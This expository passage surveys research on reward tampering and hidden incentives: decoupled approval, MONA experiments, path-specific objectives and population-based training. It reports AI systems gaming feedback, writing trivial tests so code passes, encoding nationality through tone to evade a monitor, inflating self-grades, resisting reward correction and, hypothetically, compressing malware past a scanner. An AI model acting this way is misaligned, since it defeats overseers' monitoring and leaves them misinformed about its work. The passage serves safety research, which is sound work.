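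Self-aggrandizing actions are a particular problem for chatbots. A robot can ask about pushing a block without pushing it, but a person has to read a chatbot's answer to judge it. A flattering or misleading answer can therefore influence its own rating even when it is only a query, and drawing the query separately from the action would not remove this influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses the term *feedback gaming* for a model manipulating users into giving ratings that don't reflect their interests. The paper avoids "tampering" because the models it studies seem to exploit flaws in how users rate answers rather than change users' preferences in a deep or lasting way.

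*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes another way for a model to influence its own feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and training favors answers like the ones they preferred. Suppose half of a model's answers are helpful and often mention "AI", while the rest are poor and rarely mention it. People choose the helpful answers, but the comparisons don't record why, so training also reinforces the mentions of "AI". The same could happen with political propaganda or brand promotion. Here too the distortion depends on which answers people are judging, so independent sampling would not remove it.

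### Accurate approval and accidental tampering

Decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor's true feedback is right. Correct feedback may be harder to give than in the ordinary setup, because the supervisor has to judge an action that the agent may never take, without seeing what it would have led to. The simulated approver in REALab could do this because it had already learned the task, and it could score all of the roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but they did not test their own method with people.

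However, the supervisor doesn't have to recognize tampering. If the assistant asks about overwriting the ratings file, the supervisor only has to see that this wouldn't help the user, not that it would also corrupt the training data. Shah considers this a fairly weak requirement.

But a supervisor who is indifferent to tampering gives the agent no reason to avoid it. If throwing a register aside gets the agent to an apple slightly faster, accurate approval of the apple-gathering will favor throwing it. Decoupling removes the extra reward from the corrupted score, but not any other reason for taking the same action.

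Shah also points out that REALab resets the world after every episode, which undoes the tampering. Outside a simulation, some tampering would be permanent. If an agent rewrites the code for its own reward function while exploring, the training signal is gone, even though training would not have reinforced the action. Decoupled approval therefore suits cases where each act of tampering does little harm and only a habit of tampering would be dangerous. Shah adds that a future system that reasons about its actions in advance, instead of learning mainly by trial and error, might never tamper if it had no incentive to.

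A more basic difficulty is that decoupled approval doesn't settle which of the user's standards should count if the personal assistant changes what the user wants. A corrupt-feedback process has one true feedback function, δ, and any departure from it counts as corruption. But the user's later approval may be sincere, in which case the model contains no corruption to cancel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead models people whose standards change, partly because of what the AI does, so the same event can be good by a user's old standards and bad by their new ones. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment in such cases and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

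### Later work with language models

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls decoupled approval "a particularly pure version" of process-based feedback. Process-based feedback scores each action or step of reasoning, while outcome-based feedback scores the final result. An assistant that learned from ratings of its individual actions could still change its user's preferences, but later changes in the user's satisfaction would not affect the scores of the actions that caused them.

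The paper's experiments don't test this, because the language models were trained on school mathematics problems, which offer no opportunity to influence a user. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5 percent of answers wrong, about the same as the 22.3 percent for a model trained on full worked solutions. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake in 19.8 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for the second. The paper lists avoiding tampering among the advantages of process-based feedback that researchers had yet to confirm by experiment.

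In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a related separation between a model's actions and its reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answers, and the grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

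When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, it graded its summaries at about 0.95, while their measured accuracy was about 0.05. A version that never graded itself reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. On the other two tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right, models whose grades didn't affect their reward barely inflated them. A model could also inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it got 75 percent of the arithmetic right.

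The remaining gap of 0.55 is consistent with the mathematics of decoupled approval. When the reward doesn't depend on the grade, training doesn't raise or lower the grade on average, and so doesn't correct a model that was already overconfident. To get honest grades, a designer would have to reward their accuracy.

Africa and Ting removed the model's influence more directly than decoupled approval does, because they had an accuracy measure the model couldn't influence. Their result supports the idea that the link between grade and reward causes much of the inflation. It doesn't show that independent queries would work when no such measure exists, which is the problem decoupled approval addresses. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward, if it understood that people use the grades to decide whether to deploy it or what to train it on next.

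## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Decoupled approval protects the feedback on a single step. An agent that also learns from later rewards can gain by changing how those rewards are produced, for instance by rewriting the program that computes them. Researchers have designed some training objectives that exclude only this effect, others that exclude any effect through a chosen part of the world, and others that exclude every effect beyond the current step.

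### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two adjustable weights determine its reward:

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the area) + (rock weight × rocks in the area).

The designers want only diamonds, so the weights should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the initial weights reward rocks. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the weights. The agent can also change each weight itself by stepping on a tile.

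Suppose the weights start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks.

| What the agent does | Reward by the weights in force at the end | Reward by today's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Sets both weights to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | 1 |
| Visits the user, then gathers the diamond | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so it sets both weights to +1. An agent that uses *current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work, scores every predicted future state with today's weights. It gains nothing by tampering, because two rocks and a diamond score 1 no matter how the weights change later.

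The agent may still resist correction. If it foresees that new weights would change its later choices, it avoids the user, because a visit would lead it to gather the diamond, which its current weights score at −1. It therefore keeps the mistaken weights and gathers rocks. But an agent that plans as though it would keep following its current weights, even if they were changed, has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

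Sarsa and Q-learning differed in the same way when an operator could override the agent, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that each algorithm may behave here as it did there. They think the better choice depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or being able to change it.

Their result for the agent that accepts correction assumes that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world and that the reward for a state depends only on that state. If the reward function could directly affect the world, an agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate. For the agent that anticipates changes, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. The method covers only the reward function, so an agent can still give that function false inputs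 through its sensors.

### Excluding chosen causal routes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* extends this idea to anything the agent should not use as a means to an end. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Users' preferences are an example, since nobody wants to write down which preferences a recommender should give people.

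Their objective compares each action with a default action. It scores an action by the return it would bring if the delicate part of the world developed as it would have under the default:

score of a = expected return from a, with the delicate part as it would be under the default action.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person were still blocking the short way, which makes that route worthless, so the agent takes the long way.

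If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When each step had a 10 percent chance of being a random action, the agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the cleared path, which raised its average return to 1.43. The objective removes the incentive to push but lets the agent benefit from a push that has already happened.

To use this method, a designer has to identify the delicate parts of the world, choose a default, and know how the delicate parts would develop under it. Experiments generally can't show that development beyond a single step. Suppose a recommendation makes a user visit more often, and the extra visits affect both later clicks and later tastes. The designer needs to know how many clicks would follow if the extra visits took place but the user's tastes developed as though they hadn't. No experiment can create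 both conditions at once, but the designer can do so in a simulator by setting the simulated tastes directly.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy. If that isn't possible, a designer can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold that part at its present value. Current-reward-function optimization takes the last approach, treating the reward function as the delicate part.

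They tested all three versions in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, using the path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy. Users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Over 100 runs, each version slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they show each user the same topics more often.

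### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Path-specific objectives protect only what the designer thought to list. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", needs no list because it cuts off every effect beyond the current step. It targets *multi-step reward hacks*, which are plans that earn high reward in an undesired way and need at least two steps to work.

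Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA score an action a in state s as follows:

ordinary score = r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

MONA score = r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The MONA score excludes later rewards, which is equivalent to training with a discount factor of zero on the sum of reward and approval. To implement this, a programmer can split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward, and run an ordinary policy gradient.

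Without the approval, the agent would be useless for most long tasks. In the earlier investment example, a myopic agent counts only the immediate cost of 1. An overseer who understands investing can add an approval of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the later reward, which brings the score to 1.7, the same as in ordinary training. If the agent finds a plan that raises later rewards in a way the overseer doesn't understand, the approval stays at zero and training gives the agent no credit for those rewards, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the plan as harmful.

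In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as replacing foresight through optimization with foresight through reward. Process-based feedback alone isn't enough for this, because ordinary training on its scores still credits an early step for the rewards of later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams from *Agent Incentives* to show that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current reward and the current approval, but not later states and rewards. Within a step, it can therefore still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The designer has to decide where each step ends and make sure that the approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, but doesn't need a causal map of the world.

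### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same feedback, so the only difference was whether later rewards also reinforced earlier actions.

In the first environment, test-driven development, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. The first model then writes code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for long code. The model was already good at these problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each method ten times.

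Under ordinary training, writing easy tests increases the reward because it makes the second step easier. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Across the evaluation problems, MONA received less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

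In the loan experiment, the same kind of model summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any summary that mentions or hints at the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it in 70 percent of cases. The reward is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

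The ordinary model scored nearly perfectly, although its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, its summaries treated the Welsh applicant's finances favorably but warned that the English applicant's identical figures needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

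An accident suggests that the reward for the final decision was enough to teach the ordinary model its code, without the monitor pushing it to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

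The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But it can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If delivering one box takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the returns are 0.92 and 1.80.

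Here the approval came from the estimated future returns of a policy that always delivers exactly one box. With a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it could do the task well without hacking at some horizon.

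Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works simply by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. They started an agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior and taught the intended one in about as many steps as learning it from scratch.

The researchers built all three environments so that hacking would be likely and easy to see. They also tried a fourth, in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by colluding. Under ordinary training, the models explored collusion but never settled on it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

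### Approval that depends on outcomes

If an overseer waits to see what follows an action and bases the approval on that, the later rewards go back into the score, even though the approval may seem more accurate. The 2.7 for investing would then come from the payoff itself, whether or not anyone understood why investing works, and blocking the camera would earn approval in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version of this in the loan task. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and based the approval on whether the decision was correct. This prevents the agent from developing a private code with its later self. But the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. Freezing the model did not remove the incentive to influence the decision, much as freezing a trained target network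 does not.

Ordinary training on this task had begun with the same kind of hack. Early on, a frozen model could use the agent's summaries about as well as the agent could. Later, the agent read them better than the frozen model did, which indicates a code that relied on both steps.

The paper orders six ways of constructing the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them do so.
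2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task from that point, in a simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
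6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates the approval as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to often be the right one, and used it in their main experiments. The first is more restrictive, because it's usually easier to judge a plan than to carry it out. With the third, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality signal and bet on a high reward without telling the overseer why. With the fourth, the agent can nudge whoever finishes the task into completing a hack, as the frozen model in the loan task shows. The fifth protects only against hacks that exploit something missing from the simulator, and the sixth is ordinary reinforcement learning.

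Letting the overseer see some outcomes may be acceptable. In the comments on the blog post, Shah recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens, because this seems safe and would catch simple mistakes.

The paper also discusses a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery in chatbots by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. This would address flattery, a single-step hack that MONA does not prevent, but it would let later consequences affect the score again. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving human overseers better tools.

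### A learned overseer

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. Anyone with such a policy could use it instead of training another. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with an overseer that had to learn. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behavior and the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

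| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from an ideal policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that the MONA researchers released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The bottom row comes from a single new run.

The zero in the bottom row is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Heath's pilot runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best run used 1,536 steps, and its agent had an average true return of −0.363. An agent that did nothing for the full 50 steps of an episode would get −0.5, so this one had barely begun to learn the task. It had little chance to discover a hack that takes longer than the task itself. Heath notes that with more training the agent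 might have learned the intended behavior or learned to block the camera, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent policy.

### When the cost is worth paying

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximize total reward. It also gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it, since no overseer would have approved of the move in advance.

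The agent can still surpass its overseer. If the approval equals the future return that an expert would achieve after each action, a perfectly optimized MONA agent provably does at least as well as the expert. It picks the best action at every step rather than copying the expert.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and expected MONA to become important once systems could hack their rewards in ways nobody could detect or fix. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

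Ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab. Suppose an agent earning money online starts sending malicious software by email, and a scanner catches it. Ordinary training with a penalty from the scanner might teach the agent to compress the software so that it passes. With MONA, compressing the software would earn no extra approval, because an overseer who has never thought about compression sees no benefit in it. This holds only if the scanner's verdict comes at a later step, since MONA would reward compression too if the agent sent the software and it passed the scan in the same step.

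The length of a step therefore matters. In the test-driven experiment, the MONA agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, a hack that takes only one step. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage in any one of them, but admit that this could severely constrain a very capable system.

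Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. A longer horizon usually brings better performance and more hacking, but not always. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. A short-sighted agent could arrive at a hack by chance in the same way, if each step in setting it up happened to look good.

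Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that a trained model may have goals other than its reward. Such a model could reason about its own future and choose an action that commits its later selves to a plan, even though training never rewarded this. MONA also applies only to the agent's own updates, so a separate process that selects agents by total return could still favor those that influence the future.

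## Outer loops that reward influence the inner learner ignores

Selecting among learners by their results can restore an incentive that their own updates hide. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, learners that ignored their effect on later data when trained alone began to exploit it under such selection.

The ordinary training updates are the *inner loop*, and the process that selects or adjusts learners is the *outer loop*. The *interval* is the number of inner steps between outer steps. A stop-gradient or a discount factor of zero changes only the inner loop. The outer loop needs only a score for each learner, not derivatives, and that score depends on everything that affected the learner's results, including any changes the learner made to its own data. In an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and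 colleagues warned that adding such a loop to online training can create an incentive to shift the data.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments is *population-based training*, or PBT, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Its usual purpose is to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that gradient descent doesn't adjust, such as the step size (also called the learning rate). The version that Krueger and colleagues used works as follows:

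1. Train a population of learners in parallel for one interval, each with its own parameters and hyperparameters.
2. Score every learner.
3. Replace the lowest-scoring 20 percent with copies of learners from the highest-scoring 20 percent, including both parameters and hyperparameters.
4. Change the hyperparameters slightly at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. Return to the first step.

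The score that the outer loop uses for selection can differ from the loss that the inner loop minimizes. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models by gradient descent but selected them by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimize directly. This raised the BLEU score on the test set from 22.30 to 22.65.

They also give a toy example in which selection lets two learners reach a maximum that neither could reach by following its own gradient. The goal is to maximize 1.2 − (a² + b²), but one learner has a gradient only for a and the other only for b. Both start at a = b = 0.9. When they train separately, each learner brings one variable to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, for a final value of about 0.4. Under PBT, the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes the direction of its updates. The pair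 then reaches the maximum, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

Copying also makes PBT select for influence on data particularly strongly. Most hyperparameter searches can change a learner's behavior only through its settings, whereas PBT can directly copy parameters that happen to produce useful influence, many times during a single training run.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built one test for supervised learning and one for reinforcement learning. Both let a learner give up some performance now to make the next step easier, and a learner that doesn't make this trade passes.

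In the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. The second number always has mean 0 and variance 1. The first is either exactly 0 or has mean 0 and variance σ², depending on a hidden state set by the learner's own prediction. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 at the next step.

The best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. Predicting c instead of 0 for the second number raises its expected squared error from 1 to 1 + c², so crossing the threshold adds just over 0.25. Crossing it also removes σ² from the error at the next step, so it lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 and 0 has an expected error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts 0 and 0.51 has about 1.26. Gradient descent still moves the second prediction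 back towards 0, because the reduction appears in a later loss and no gradient connects that loss to the earlier prediction.

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent that cooperates with probability p at every step gets an average reward of (p − 1)/2. The slope with respect to p is +1/2, which is the sum of an output term of −1/2 and a data term of +1.

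The agent can't observe its previous action, and its policy is a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a discount factor of zero. On average, its updates reflect only the immediate −1/2, so the agent learns to defect, which is the intended behavior here. The agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because that means something in its training rewarded giving up immediate reward to increase reward at a later step.

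In both tests, PBT tunes the learning rate and scores each learner on the last step of the interval alone.

### Results of the tests

Without an outer loop, gradient descent and REINFORCE almost never exploited their influence. Under PBT, learners often failed both tests, and failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. The largest populations had 1,000 learners and the smallest had 10. (Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, later published code for replicating parts of the reinforcement-learning test.)

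A larger population is more likely to start with an agent that already cooperates. The agents' starting parameters came from a standard normal distribution, so a population of 1,000 begins with about 14 agents that cooperate more than 90 percent of the time, while a population of 10 usually begins with none. PBT can then spread the cooperative agents' behavior before the inner loop removes it.

Selection can do this quickly. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) analyzes a version of PBT in which the chance of copying a learner is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. An agent that always cooperates scores 1/2 more than one that always defects, so each round of copying multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by about 1.65. If 1 percent of the agents cooperate at first, and nothing else changes their behavior, cooperators are a majority after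 ten rounds.

In the actual test, the inner loop counteracts selection by training agents to cooperate less between rounds. With a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE takes about 27 average steps to reduce an agent's cooperation rate from 90 to 50 percent. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 2,700. An interval of 100 steps therefore gives a fast learner enough time to unlearn cooperation before PBT can copy it, but an interval of one step doesn't. Selection could also favor low learning rates, since an agent that learns slowly keeps cooperating for longer.

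However, shorter intervals don't always favor influence. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, studied PBT in simulated control tasks and found that frequent selection favored learners that improved quickly and discarded those that would have done better in the long run. In the unit tests, influence raises reward at the next step, so even a short interval is long enough for selection to favor it. If the increase came 500 steps later, selecting every ten steps could eliminate the learners that gave up immediate reward before any of them benefited.

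Doulazmi and colleagues address the problem by dividing the population into groups with different selection intervals. The fastest group undergoes selection every million steps and the slowest every 50 million. They didn't study how learners influence their own data, but using different intervals in a recommender would likewise allow selection to reward slower changes in the audience.

### Why an interval of one step can be enough

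PBT caused failures even with an interval of one step, where each score is a single reward. That reward still depends on the agent's previous action. Because an agent's policy hardly changes between steps, an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to score better.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and PBT replaces one agent after each step. They describe only the first two steps, but the rest follow from the reward table.

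| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 1 |
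| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 replaces agent 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | |

A defector gains for one step and then bears the consequences of its own defection. Copying replaces an agent's policy but not its environment, so each newly converted defector also gains for one step. Even so, defection never spreads beyond two agents.

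The example explains how cooperation survives, but not how it begins. A single cooperator among defectors would earn −1, and PBT would replace it immediately. Cooperation can begin in the real test because the agents start with different policies, choose their actions at random, and score better on average if they are more likely to cooperate.

To separate this effect from that of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop. This learner adjusted the agent's parameter to raise the total reward over the interval. Cooperation now appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

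A short calculation shows why. Over T steps, an agent that cooperates with probability p pays an average of Tp/2. It receives only (T − 1)p in return, because the benefit of the last action arrives after the interval ends. The slope in p is therefore

(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1.

With T = 1 this is −1/2, the same as in the inner loop, so the outer loop only adds to the pressure to defect. With T = 10 it is +4. (Q-learning with a discount factor of zero can fail the same test with no outer loop at all.)

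### A simulated recommender

The unit tests are deliberately artificial, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict which article the user will click.

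Recommendations make each type of user more or less likely to return, depending on how much those users like the top article, and always increase their interest in that kind of article. Both effects can make clicks easier to predict by making the audience and each type's tastes more uniform.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training (PBT) and 20 without, using the same random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders, which started with identical users but then developed separate audiences. With PBT, the 20 percent of recommenders with the lowest accuracy copied the weights of the most accurate ones every ten steps. There was no hyperparameter search, so any difference between the two conditions came from copying alone.

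PBT helped the recommenders learn faster and reach higher accuracy. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests had changed more by the end. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. Gradient descent alone also produced drift in this simulation, so the outer loop sped up drift that would have happened without it.

Some of the extra drift could be a side effect of greater accuracy, but Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above about 60 percent accuracy, those trained with PBT changed both the mix of users and their interests more than the others did. Below that level, the PBT-trained recommenders changed both less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive that PBT reveals.

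The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the averages combine recommenders at different stages of training. Two groups with equal accuracy may have been influencing their users for different lengths of time. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, appearing when user types were about equally common at first and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

### Context swapping

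Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, each learner reaches the next round without returning to a copy it has influenced.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then lowers a learner's own reward, and the benefit goes to the next learner to enter that copy. Suppose one agent out of ten cooperates and the others defect. After the first move, the cooperator earns −1 again, because it enters a copy where the previous agent defected. The agent that takes its old place earns 1/2, and the other eight earn −1/2. The cooperator now has the lowest score, so PBT replaces it.

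Decoupled approval is similar because the action that inflates the feedback doesn't receive the credit. Neither method stops a learner from changing its environment, but context swapping gives the benefit of the change to a competitor.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced undesired behavior to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. That rate is too low to fail the test, but far higher than it would be if swapping worked perfectly.

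Swapping didn't work in the recommender simulation. With PBT, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable there because the audiences become different from each other, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A company could rotate its recommenders between regions, but this would violate the assumption because people in different regions read and share the same stories.

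A designer can instead change the score the outer loop uses, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did in the same simulation with their path-specific score.

### Developers as an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulations with PBT and with an outer REINFORCE loop. Developers also select among models when they tune hyperparameters, choose which saved version of a model to release, or test several versions on users. These choices can also reward influence, but only if the score used to compare the models includes the effects of each model's own outputs.

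In the bank-run example, the event has probability 0.2 + 0.5q when the forecaster reports q, and training with a stop-gradient leads to the accurate report of 0.4. Suppose a developer uses squared error to compare this forecaster with a second one that always reports 0.

| Scored on | Accurate forecaster (0.4) | Forecaster that reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes recorded while the first was in use | 0.24 | 0.40 |
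| Outcomes after each one's own reports | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The accurate forecaster scores much better when both are tested on recorded outcomes. But if the developer gives each forecaster its own readers and scores it on what happens next, the inaccurate one scores better. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want a manipulative forecaster and doesn't know that the report affects the event.

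The same reasoning applies to a hyperparameter search. Suppose a developer runs the prisoner's dilemma test with several discount factors γ and keeps the run with the highest average reward. Cooperating is worth −1/2 + γ, so REINFORCE learns to cooperate if γ is above 1/2. Those runs end with an average reward near 0, while the runs with γ = 0 end near −1/2, so the search would discard γ = 0, the setting that made the agent myopic.

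If the developer fixes γ at zero, the search has less variation to select from, but training runs with identical settings can still differ by chance. Doulazmi and colleagues found that selection among such runs can greatly improve performance even without tuning any hyperparameters. If one of the chance differences is a useful influence on the data, selection will favor that too. This is an inference, because their experiments measured only reward. In support of the general point, Borghi and colleagues prove that if one hyperparameter setting is best, as judged by the outer score after training rather than the training loss, and selection is strong enough, the population's average setting moves towards it.

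Choosing between saved versions of a model, or *checkpoints*, is usually a weaker outer loop than PBT, because it selects only once and the chosen model doesn't produce further candidates. But developers often start the next round of training from the version they released. Over many releases, this resembles PBT with a very long interval between selections.

Automation can make such loops much faster. In 2026, Anthropic built automated researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct alignment failures in other models. Each one proposes a method, trains a target model for about 30 minutes, and repeats this many times to improve scores on safety benchmarks. If the benchmark questions stay the same whatever the target model answers, this loop does not reward influencing later data. An equally fast loop that scored models on their interactions with live users would reward that influence.

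An *A/B test* does score models on live users, by randomly assigning people to different versions of a product and comparing the results. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in a paper listed by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI (2022)), point out that anyone choosing which recommender to deploy is also implicitly choosing which internal states to induce in its users. If a version changes people's tastes during the test so that they click more, the extra clicks count in its favor. Reassigning people to a new version every day would weaken this effect, as context swapping does, because each version would receive users the others had already influenced.

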